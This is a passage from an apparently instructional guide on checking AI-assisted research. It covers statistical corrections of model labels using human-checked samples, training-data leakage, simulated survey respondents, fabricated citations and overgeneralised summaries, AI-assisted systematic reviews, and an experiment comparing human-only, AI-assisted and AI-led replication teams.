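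Measuring agreement between reviewers won't expose the errors they accept from the model, because people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree with each other. Statistical corrections based on a validation sample would also fail if the people labeling it accepted the model's wrong answers, since the corrections rely on that sample to reveal the model's errors. Those people therefore need to label the sample without seeing the model's answers, even if others see them while reviewing the rest.

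### What published studies check

Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers published from 2022 to September 2025 and found 27 with a total of 50 separate measurement tasks. In 47 of those tasks, a model labelled or coded data. The original researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, five of which supplied data for the paper's main analysis. Some researchers may have made checks that they did not report, and the method was new when these papers appeared. But later researchers are likely to copy papers in leading journals.

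The most common check, used in 39 tasks, compared the model's labels with another measurement of the same thing. That measurement was not always a good standard. Some teams reported only low or moderate agreement between their human annotators, and others did not report agreement. In eight tasks, the standard came from an off-the-shelf program, and in six of those the researchers did not report checking whether the program worked on the task. Many researchers also measured agreement as a simple percentage, which can be high by chance. If 5% of posts are hostile, a model that labels every post "not hostile" will match the correct labels 95% of the time.

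Errors are also hard to identify if nobody has defined the category. In 29 tasks, the prompt described the category with only a word or short phrase, such as asking whether a post was "offensive". One study found that putting a detailed definition in the prompt sometimes made the labels worse. Desai and colleagues argue that researchers still need a precise definition to judge the labels against.

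In 28 of the 42 tasks with some validation, the researchers made only one kind of check. Researchers can also check whether the model is measuring something related to the concept instead of the concept itself. For the forums, the researcher could give the model harmless comments full of violent words, which would probably expose its trouble with gamers' jokes. But checking whether the labels support an expected hypothesis could mislead her. If she expected gamers to be more hostile, the false gap would look like confirmation that the labels were good.

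Some teams compared very few machine labels with human ones. In one case, people had labelled 50 of 68,000 posts. If the forum researcher read 25 comments from each forum, she could expect to find one harmless comment with the wrong label from the cookery forum and two or three from the gaming forum.

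## Correcting an estimate with a sample checked by people

Researchers usually compare a sample of a model's labels with human ones to check whether the model is accurate enough, but they can also use the comparison to correct the finding. The model labels everything, and people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The difference between the two sets of labels on that sample shows roughly how far the model's errors have moved the result.

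Survey statisticians used this idea long before language models existed. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) turned it into a general method that works with any AI model, even if nobody knows how the model arrives at its answers.

### Correcting an average

For an average, such as the share of texts that are positive about a new law, the prediction-powered estimate is

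corrected average = (machine's average over *N* texts) + (average of human minus machine over *n* checked texts)

The first term is precise because *N* is large, but the machine's errors may bias it. The second term estimates that bias. The variance of the result is roughly

var(machine) / *N* + var(human − machine) / *n*

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts as positive. A researcher draws another 500 texts at random from the same source, and both the model and people label them.

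| | People: positive | People: not positive |
|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 120 | 40 |
| Model: not positive | 10 | 330 |

The model marked 160 of these texts positive and people marked 130, so the model overcounted by 30 texts in 500, or six percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30% minus 6%, or 24%.

The human label minus the model's is −1 for 40 texts, +1 for 10 and 0 for the rest. The variance of these differences is 0.0964, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.00019. The model's labels add 0.21/10,000, or about 0.00002. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 1.5 percentage points.

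| Estimate | Share positive | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 human labels alone | 26% | 2.0 points | 22.2% to 29.8% |
| Corrected | 24% | 1.5 points | 21.1% to 26.9% |

The researcher would need about 900 human labels to get the same precision without the model. The corrected estimate is lower than the one from human labels alone because the model marked 32% of the checked texts positive but only 30% of the others, which suggests that the checked texts happened to include a slightly higher share of positives.

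Labelling a million texts with the model would only reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to 1.4, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 checks.

### When the model is too inaccurate to help

If the model had marked 30% of the texts positive at random, the correction would still remove the bias on average, but the standard error would be about 2.9 points, worse than with the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

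human average over *n* + λ × (machine's average over *N* − machine's average over *n*)

The weighted estimate equals the original estimate when λ is 1 and uses only the human labels when λ is 0. The researcher estimates the best λ from the checked sample. In the example it is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 24.6% with a standard error of 1.3 points. In large samples, the weighted estimate is essentially never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

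### Correcting a comparison

Most studies compare groups or run a regression. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, show how to correct a regression in which the model's label is the outcome. The researcher runs the regression on the model's labels, then runs it again on the model's errors (machine minus human) in the checked sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but the text says to subtract, which is right when the error is defined this way.)

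In the forum example, the model overstated hostility by 2 percentage points on the cookery forum and by 7.6 points on the gaming forum, which produced the false gap of 5.6 points. On average, the correction brings the gap to zero. If people check 300 more comments from each forum, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 2.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the uncorrected gap. The researcher would usually report no clear difference, with an interval extending more than five points on each side of the estimate.

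Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for the same purpose. As Baumann and colleagues describe it, DSL gives valid results however biased the model is, provided that the researcher knows each text's chance of being checked and that no text's chance is zero or close to it. An unchecked text keeps the model's label. A checked text gets

machine + (human − machine) / (chance of being checked)

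This can produce strange values that are right on average. Suppose the model gives 20 harmless comments the value 1, for hostile, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of being checked. On average, people check one of them, and its value becomes 1 − 1/0.05, or −19. The other 19 keep the value 1, so the total is zero, the correct number of hostile comments.

If every text has the same chance of being checked, this form of DSL gives the prediction-powered estimate of an average. Its advantage is that the chances can differ, so a researcher can check more comments from the forum where mistakes seem likely. Confidence-driven inference, a related method by Gligorić and colleagues, trains a program to predict which texts the model has mislabelled, and people then check more of those.

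### Predictions need a different safeguard

Ludwig and colleagues distinguish using a model to measure something in a text, such as the topic of a bill, from using it to predict an outcome, such as whether the bill will pass. Corrections like those above are for measurement, which they call an estimation problem. In a prediction problem, the researcher can score the model against the known outcomes of old bills, without human labels. But the score may mislead if the model's training data included the bills or news about them.

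To test for this, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. It completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, a similar instruction increased the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

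GPT-4o also correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time and the Senate 92.5% of the time. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6% the Senate, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right more often, 92.6% and 94% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it was trained on the bills, much weaker than the exact completions, although Ludwig and colleagues treat the accuracy as a result of that training.

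People who check a model's predictions against what happened can't tell whether a correct prediction came from memorised text. Researchers can guard against this by testing the model on documents it cannot have seen, for example by using a model with fixed, published weights and texts written after its release. Memorised text matters less for measurement, because if people check a random sample of the texts being studied, the correction works whether or not the model has seen them.

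### Whether corrections hide real effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to avoid wrong conclusions. Combining human labels with the model's, without a correction, left Type I error rates of 30–40%. Using 100 human labels and none from the model lowered the rate to about 10%. DSL and confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended level but increased Type II errors by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend using human labels alone when a false discovery would be the worst outcome.

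Much of this increase is a consequence of the comparison, which is with the result from the full set of human labels. An analysis based on a few hundred human labels will miss many differences that are significant in the full set, with or without a model. If 20% of the cookery comments and 25% of the gaming comments were really hostile, the chances of a statistically significant result would be about:

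| Labels used | Chance of detecting the 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| Human labels for all 4,000 comments | 97% |
| Model's labels, corrected with 600 human labels | 44% |
| 600 human labels alone | 31% |

The uncorrected labels would detect the gap almost every time. But they would also show a significant gap about 98% of the time if there were none, so a significant result from them is little evidence of a real gap.

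The simulations by Ludwig and colleagues support this defence of the corrections. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had a model label the topics, and revealed the human labels for 250. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. In every combination of topic, model and prompt, the corrected estimates had a lower average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Checking 125 bills gave similar results.

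These bills were a favourable case, because trained annotators had sorted them into well-defined topics. Baumann and colleagues' tasks included political ideology and other concepts that models label badly, and a correction gains little when the model's labels are poor. One of their combinations used DSL on the texts where the model was least confident. If the other texts had no chance of being checked, this broke the condition DSL depends on, and the results reveal little about how DSL performs when used properly.

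Correcting an estimate with a sample checked by people produces fewer false effects than using the model's labels uncorrected, but it misses more real ones. If the model is reasonably accurate, the correction should usually find more real effects than the same human labels used alone. With 100 checks, neither of these last two methods is good at finding small effects. Baumann and colleagues found that even with 1,000 human labels and no model, about 20% of conclusions differed from those based on the full data.

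Correction also gives researchers less room to choose a model or prompt that produces the result they want, because every corrected estimate targets the same quantity. The estimates still differ by chance, so a researcher who tries many models or prompts could pick a favourable estimate.

### How the checked sample can mislead

The correction fails if the checked texts differ from the rest in ways that affect the model's errors. If the forum researcher checked 600 comments from the cookery forum and none from the gaming forum, she would subtract 2 points from both rates, and the false gap of 5.6 points would remain. Checking texts that look interesting, or the first few hundred in a file, can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. If some texts were more likely to be checked than others, the researcher can adjust for that only if she knows each text's chance of being checked.

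Very small samples can make the correction look more certain than it is. Suppose the researcher in the first example had checked only 20 texts. A model that is wrong on 10% of texts has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 20. If that happened, the usual formula would put both the bias and its uncertainty at zero, and would give an interval of 29.1% to 30.9%. Rare categories, like the leopard photographs, cause the same problem in larger samples.

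The human labels can also be wrong. The correction moves the estimate toward what the checkers would have found if they had labelled everything. If they miss one in ten positive texts and make no other mistakes, the corrected estimate will be about a tenth too low on average. More checks by the same people would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

The problem is worse if the checkers see the model's answers and accept some of its errors. Suppose they had caught only half the mistakes in the first example, finding 20 texts that the model wrongly marked positive and five that it missed. The correction would be three points instead of six, giving an estimate of 27%. The standard error would fall from 1.5 points to 1.1, because the people and the model would seem to agree more often.

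### When there is no agreed truth

All these methods assume that somebody could label a text correctly, given enough time. That is plausible for the topic of a bill, but less so for whether a speech is hostile to immigrants.

One response is to define the concept as whatever a particular model outputs. This removes measurement error by definition, but researchers who use different models are then studying different things. Ludwig and colleagues ask what anyone would have learned if 60% of models and prompts produced a positive relationship and 40% a negative one. They suggest studying cases where model outputs differ from experts' judgments, which may help researchers work out what they mean by the concept.

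Another response is to treat every label, human or machine, as an imperfect measurement of something nobody can observe directly. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains a classic result that seems to make this possible. Three yes-or-no labels for each text can form eight patterns. The patterns' shares add up to 100%, so the researcher has seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of "yes" texts and, for each labeller, the chance of saying "yes" when the right answer is "yes" and the chance of saying it when the right answer is "no". If each labeller does better than chance, the researcher can solve for all seven without knowing the right answer for any text.

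The solution also requires the labellers' mistakes to be independent, and language models' mistakes are not. Dell and Rambachan cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 13% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 60% and 33%. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly related. Dell and Rambachan also tested for independence on bills and on speeches about immigration, and rejected it by a wide margin for different prompts given to the same model.

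Researchers can instead report a range of possible answers. Xiaohong Chen, Rambachan and Tamer use results from standard tests to set upper limits on how inaccurate models could be and how often they could make the same mistake. Researchers could then state how much worse the models would have to perform than they did on those tests for the conclusion to change. But most tests measure performance on exams and programming, which may be a poor guide to how well models judge the tone of a speech.

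Dell and Rambachan still prefer a checked sample wherever people can agree on a procedure they would defend, such as having experts apply detailed written rules and settle disputed cases. Because the experts label only a small sample, researchers may be able to get better judgments than they could when people labelled everything.

### Checked labels from somewhere else

Sometimes the right answer is clear, but people have recorded it only for another place or year. For example, a government may have surveyed burned fields in one district, while the researcher has only satellite images of another.

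Models often do worse when researchers use them somewhere new. In a study of satellite-based predictions of 115 social and environmental variables, the median share of variation explained fell from 44% to 22% when the test areas were further from the training areas. Dell and Rambachan found that a model of living standards trained in Kenya lost about 80% of its predictive value in Ethiopia.

To use the old survey, the researcher has to assume that something is the same in both places. Suppose 40% of the fields in the surveyed district had burned, and the model marked 90% of the burned fields and 10% of the unburned ones as burned. In the new district it marks 26% of the fields. The answer depends on the assumption:

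- *Measurement stability* means that the model has the same error rates in both districts. The true share is then (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%.
- *Outcome stability* means that a mark is equally trustworthy in both districts. In the surveyed district, 86% of marked fields and 7% of unmarked ones had burned, which gives about 27% for the new district.
- Simply subtracting the model's average error in the surveyed district, two points, gives 24%.

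Measurement stability and outcome stability can't both hold unless the districts have the same true shares or the model's output perfectly reveals the truth. A larger survey of the first district would not show which assumption to use.

Dell and Rambachan suggest asking what causes what. Burning changes how a field looks from above, and this effect should be similar elsewhere, so measurement stability is a reasonable starting point. Phone records only help to predict whether someone is poor, so outcome stability may be more plausible for them. A text's meaning affects its label much as burning affects an image, which seems to favour measurement stability. But the model in the forum example had different error rates on the two forums, so the researcher would still need some checks on the new forum.

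### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of people who answer surveys or take part in experiments. They give the model a person's age, sex and education, for example, and ask it to answer as that person would. Others build a "digital twin" from someone's interviews or earlier answers.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of validating such simulations. Researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in some studies, then use the model in a related study without human data. The largest test of this kind, by Cui and colleagues, covered 156 published experiments. Simulated participants reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model.

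However, the simulations also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were *not* significant with people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be about equally likely whether or not people had shown the effect, so it would be almost useless as evidence for the effect. Some of the human studies may have missed real effects, but that is unlikely to explain so high a figure.

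Other measures of agreement also miss some errors. Two large comparisons found correlations of roughly 0.85 and 0.5 between simulated and human effect sizes, but the simulations overestimated the effects in both. Correlation can't reveal this, since it would be perfect even if every simulated effect were twice the human one. In a study of 1,000 digital twins, the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The remaining errors could distort a comparison between groups, as errors did with the forums. Some researchers test whether readers can tell simulated answers from real ones, but this measures how natural the answers sound, not whether each answer is as common as it would be among real people.

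A model may also reproduce a famous experiment because the result was in its training data, so good performance on published experiments is weak evidence of how well it will do on a new one. Ludwig and colleagues therefore treat simulation as an estimation problem that needs protection from training leakage too.

Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploratory work, such as finding confusing questions or choosing which design to test on people. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones, as with the texts. The benefit may be small because people's answers are hard to predict. In the first example, the model's labels correlated at about 0.77 with the human labels, and with the best weight, 500 human labels gave the same precision as about 1,100 would have given alone. If simulated answers correlated at 0.3 with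 real people's, 500 real respondents would give the precision of at most about 550, however many simulated answers the researcher added.

Researchers have proposed using models to simulate groups that are hard to reach, people in the past, and participants in experiments that would be unethical to run. In these cases, there is often no human sample to correct the model's answers. A researcher can use data from another group or period, but then has to assume that the model's errors are similar for the people being studied, without data from them to check this.

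## Checking citations, summaries and evidence reviews

Researchers can look up a citation, whereas they often have nothing to compare a simulated survey answer with. In a literature review that an AI helped write, they can check whether each cited work exists, then whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and finally whether the studies together support the review's conclusion. Each check takes more time and judgment than the one before.

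### Whether the cited work exists

Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist. These citations are called fabricated or hallucinated references. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published in *The Lancet* an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

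CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program retrieved the record under each reference's identifier and compared it with the reference. When the two didn't match, the program filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited work. It counted the reference as fabricated if no database had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier. The program's precision was 91%, meaning that about 9% of the references it counted as fabricated, or about 360 of the 4,046, would be real works.

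Among papers from 2023, the audit found at least one fabricated reference in about one of every 2,828. For 2025 the figure was one in 458, and by the first seven weeks of 2026 it had reached one in 277. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available language models would have been published. The audit could not determine the cause, and businesses that sell fake papers may account for part of the rise.

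The audit probably missed many fabrications. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so fabrications may well be more common in that group. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers also didn't estimate what share of the fabrications their program caught.

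In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references. The share they couldn't find anywhere had been fairly stable until late 2022, and they counted only the increase since then as hallucinated. In papers from PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team also used, the increase had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. With about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 references per 10,000 papers, whereas Topaz's team counted about 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Part of this gap must come from the references that their audit left out. Zhao and colleagues' figure may also include changes unrelated to AI, such as more citations of works that the databases don't cover.

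A failed search for a reference is a reason to look further. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated. They were deliberately conservative, so some of the others may also have been fabricated.

Most of these references remain after publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated ones were still there. When Topaz's team did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. They had retracted or corrected the other 1.6%, or about 45 papers, but Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that none of these retractions or corrections concerned fake citations. Many publishers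 probably didn't know about the references yet.

### What a fabricated reference shows about the findings

A fabricated reference shows that the authors did not read the work they cited, but it doesn't show that their own measurements are wrong. If a report of a surgical trial cites an invented paper on how common the operation is, deleting the sentence that contains the citation doesn't change the trial's results.

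Editors and researchers disagree about how much this distinction should matter. In a commentary on the audit, the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argued that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that whether to retract depends on the citation's role in the paper. Topaz took a similar view, and thought a correction would often be enough for the roughly 91% of affected papers that had only one or two fabricated references. But in one paper on surgical techniques, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, which leaves little support for its conclusions.

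Resnik seems right about the findings, but a careless reference is also some evidence of carelessness elsewhere, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the paper's other citations and its data.

Hallucinated citations are most serious when the cited studies are the data, as in a systematic review, which collects the studies on a question by fixed rules. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that a hallucinated citation of this kind may amount to provable misconduct under US federal rules. Rock-Torcivia reports that 79 of the affected papers were systematic reviews. That doesn't show that any of them included results from a nonexistent trial, since the fabricated references could have been in the background sections. The audit did not separate citations that mattered to the conclusions from those that didn't,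 as the research integrity scholar Mohammad Hosseini objected.

### Whether the work says what the sentence claims

Hosseini also thought that real but inaccurate citations were a bigger problem than fabricated ones. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists examined a language model's review of research on exercise. Two of its 62 citations led only to web pages listing articles on a topic, so the specialists couldn't identify the cited articles. They also found sentences that needed a reference but had none, and citations that did not fit the text. A program that only tests whether references exist would miss most of these problems.

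A summary can also cite the right work, get every number right and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- leaving out the quantity or group, so that a finding about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general
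- moving from the past tense to the present ("lowered the risk" becomes "lowers the risk")
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

In one trial, a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them. A doctor reading only the summary would not learn that the drug was compared with a placebo or that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

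Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained at least one of these broad claims. The table shows the corresponding figures for the models' summaries, both when the models were simply asked for a summary and when they were told not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee tested these models in March 2025, and all of the models are now old.

| Summaries by | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
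|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Most models made more broad claims when asked for accuracy, so a researcher can't assume that a careful prompt replaces checking the summary. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they made such claims. But Claude 3.7 made them at twice the rate of the abstracts, and the difference only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

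Experts had also summarized the full articles for a medical newsletter, and their summaries were not clearly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

These rates probably overstate how often a summary would mislead someone. The first kind of broad claim is in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, so the overall measure comes close to counting summaries that state results in the present tense. In the detailed figures for the older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. Writing that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats when the abstract said it "did not" is a much smaller change than calling a drug safe. The study also used the original as the standard without checking whether the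 original's claims were justified.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports more favourable results. Raters judged models' scientific summaries of cancer research 88.9% faithful to their sources, compared with 61.6% for people's plain-language summaries. However, the two sets covered different papers and had different purposes, and a plain-language writer may add explanations that aren't in the source.

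Somewhat newer models seem to distort less but still leave things out. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Neither model invented or distorted anything in 75 answers, though the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 4%. But the models often failed to consider sample size, the country of the study and possible errors in the paper. Readers need these details to judge how far a result applies, so leaving them out can broaden a conclusion even when every sentence is accurate.

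Models can also understate findings. *CalBrief* (2026), a small test of briefings based on several papers, found that giving models explicit rules for matching claims to evidence made them systematically too cautious. A checker should therefore see whether the summary's main claim is stronger or weaker than the source's, and whether the two match on the group studied, the comparison and the length of the study.

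### Screening studies and extracting data

A systematic review starts with a search that may return thousands of records. Reviewers screen the titles and abstracts, discard those that don't meet the review's criteria and read the rest in full. From each study they keep, they extract details such as the number of participants, the treatment and the result. They also judge whether the study's design could have biased the result. If the studies are similar enough, a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate.

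An AI can rank or discard records and fill in the table of extracted data. A person can then check the discarded records against the review's inclusion rules and the table against the articles.

The amount of correcting needed varies a lot. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, 73% of the AI's entries were accurate on average, and every study had at least one wrong entry. About a quarter of the entries on costs were wrong. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports 92% accuracy. The AI took about 3.5 hours, and people took about 32. It made no mistakes on the country of each study, but only 58% of its entries for the time between a COVID infection and the study were right. A checker with limited time should spend little of it on countries.

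A model can produce a correct entry without using the article. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, GPT-5.2 classified cancer trials correctly 96% of the time from their abstracts and 82% from their titles alone. The titles may have contained useful clues, or the model may have memorized the trials. A model that can guess well may fill in a value that the article doesn't report. Asking it for the supporting passage lets a person check.

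Experiments comparing people who verify an AI's work with people who work alone have been very small. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trial papers and could see the AI's answers for a random half of the tasks. They were 85% accurate with the AI and 80% accurate without it, and took 27% less time with it. Because only two people took part, the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that other researchers would improve. Even with the AI's answers, 15% of the researchers' results were wrong.

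*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* tested screening, again with two people, who picked the ten most relevant records from sets of 100. When an AI had ranked the records, they found 71% more of the relevant studies and took 44% less time. A rise from 35% to 60% of relevant studies found, for example, would be a 71% gain but would still miss four in ten. Picking ten records is also easier than real screening, in which reviewers try to find every relevant study.

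Time savings can be much smaller when people check everything. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (2021) tested an older tool and found that correcting its entries took a median of 13.8 minutes per trial, compared with 16.4 minutes for extracting the data by hand. Letting the program replace the first of two human reviewers saved more time.

A person can also extract the data first and use the AI as the second reviewer, as *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* proposes. The AI's entries then can't influence the person's, and only the entries where they disagree need rechecking, though this misses any mistake that both make.

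### How one missed trial changes a conclusion

A single error can change a review's conclusion, much as a few wrong labels did with the manifestos. Suppose four trials tested whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The numbers are invented, and a larger fall is better.

| Trial | Average fall compared with placebo (mmHg) | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
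| C | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A simple meta-analysis gives each trial a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error, so that more precise trials count for more:

pooled estimate = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

standard error = 1 / √(sum of weights)

Trial D is mainly about kidney function, and its abstract barely mentions blood pressure. If an AI discards it during screening and nobody notices, the conclusion changes:

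| Data in the meta-analysis | Pooled fall (mmHg) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four trials | 1.3 | −0.2 to 2.8 |
| Trial D missed | 3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| Trial C missed | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.8 |
| All four, but D's standard error copied as 4 | 2.8 | 0.6 to 4.9 |

If the AI missed trial D, the reviewers would report that the drug works instead of reporting no clear effect. Missing trial C would hardly change their conclusion, although the AI would have found three of the four trials in both cases.

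The last row shows that one wrong entry can do almost as much damage as a missing trial. If the reviewers extracted 23 details from each trial, 91 of the 92 entries (99%) would be right.

To measure how often this happens in real reviews, researchers could run each meta-analysis twice, once with data from AI-assisted work and once with data from careful human reviewers. They could then count the changes in direction, significance and size, as Baumann and colleagues did with labels.

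A person who checks only the studies the AI kept can't find out that D is missing. Checking a sample of the discarded records helps only a little when the error is rare. If the AI discarded 1,900 records and D was the only mistake, a random sample of 200 would include it about one time in ten. The reviewers would be more likely to find D by reading the borderline records, looking through the reference lists of the trials they have and searching clinical trial registers.

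The wrong standard error is easier to find, because the article is already in the review. Reviewers short of time might check only the trials with the most weight, but they would then miss D, because the copying error has given it the least weight of the four. They could instead compare each trial's standard error with its number of participants. If D has four times as many participants as A, its standard error should be about half of A's, but the table lists it as twice as large.

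## Checking code and the choice among possible analyses

A reader can redo a meta-analysis of four trials by hand, but most quantitative studies depend on much longer calculations. For *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) collected 48 economics and political science papers whose code averaged 5,599 lines. Researchers now use AI both to write such code and to check it.

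An analysis can go wrong in two ways. The code may not implement the method the paper describes, or it may correctly implement a reasonable method that somebody chose because of its result.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

Suppose a researcher wants the average income of the people who answered a survey question. Of the 1,000 people surveyed, 990 answered, and they earn 40,000 on average. The data file records the income of each of the other ten as 999,996. If the code doesn't remove those ten, the average comes out at about 49,600, 24% too high. The program finishes without an error message, and rerunning it gives the same result. Reading the code may not help much, because the mistake is a missing line. Looking at the highest value in the income column would expose it immediately.

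The value 999,996 comes from a real survey, which used it in 1996 for people who didn't give their household income. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that a 2014 study of that survey shows how it treated the value only in its code, not in the main text or the supplement.

AI reviewers can find some mistakes of this kind. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), they noticed data loaded in reverse date order, and a setting of 365 observations a year for market data with only about 252 trading days. Human reviewers hadn't raised these problems, but finding such mistakes often required reading and running the code, which they may not have done. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people can't find them.

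Researchers can check an analysis in several ways, and each way misses something:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original code on the original data | missing files, and numbers copied wrongly into the paper | mistakes in the code, which simply happen again |
| Read the code beside the written method | steps that differ from the description | steps missing from both, such as removing the 999,996s |
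| Write new code from the written method | choices that the paper leaves out, and mistakes in the original code | mistakes that both versions share |
| Run other reasonable analyses | a result that depends on one particular choice | a flaw that all the analyses share |

### An experiment with 103 teams

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether AI helps people make these checks. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code.

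Each team worked under one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, the code or the data themselves.

Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results by running the original code, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks. These are extra analyses that test whether a result holds under other reasonable choices. The organisers counted a check as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the study's main method.

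At each event, two of the studies contained errors that the organisers already knew about but had not made public. These worked like planted errors, except that the original authors had made them. Some were mistakes in data preparation, such as merging two files incorrectly, and others were differences between the code and the article. The organisers called an error major if it could affect the study's claims.

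| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-led teams did worse than the others on most measures. The human-only and AI-assisted teams differed clearly only in the number of major errors they found. After adjusting for the study, the software and the team's experience, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7).

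The other comparisons between those two groups were null results, but some were imprecise. The adjusted difference in reproduction rates was two percentage points, with an interval from 14 points worse with AI to 11 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. ChatGPT did not clearly save time either, although people from AI-assisted teams later said it had sped up their work.

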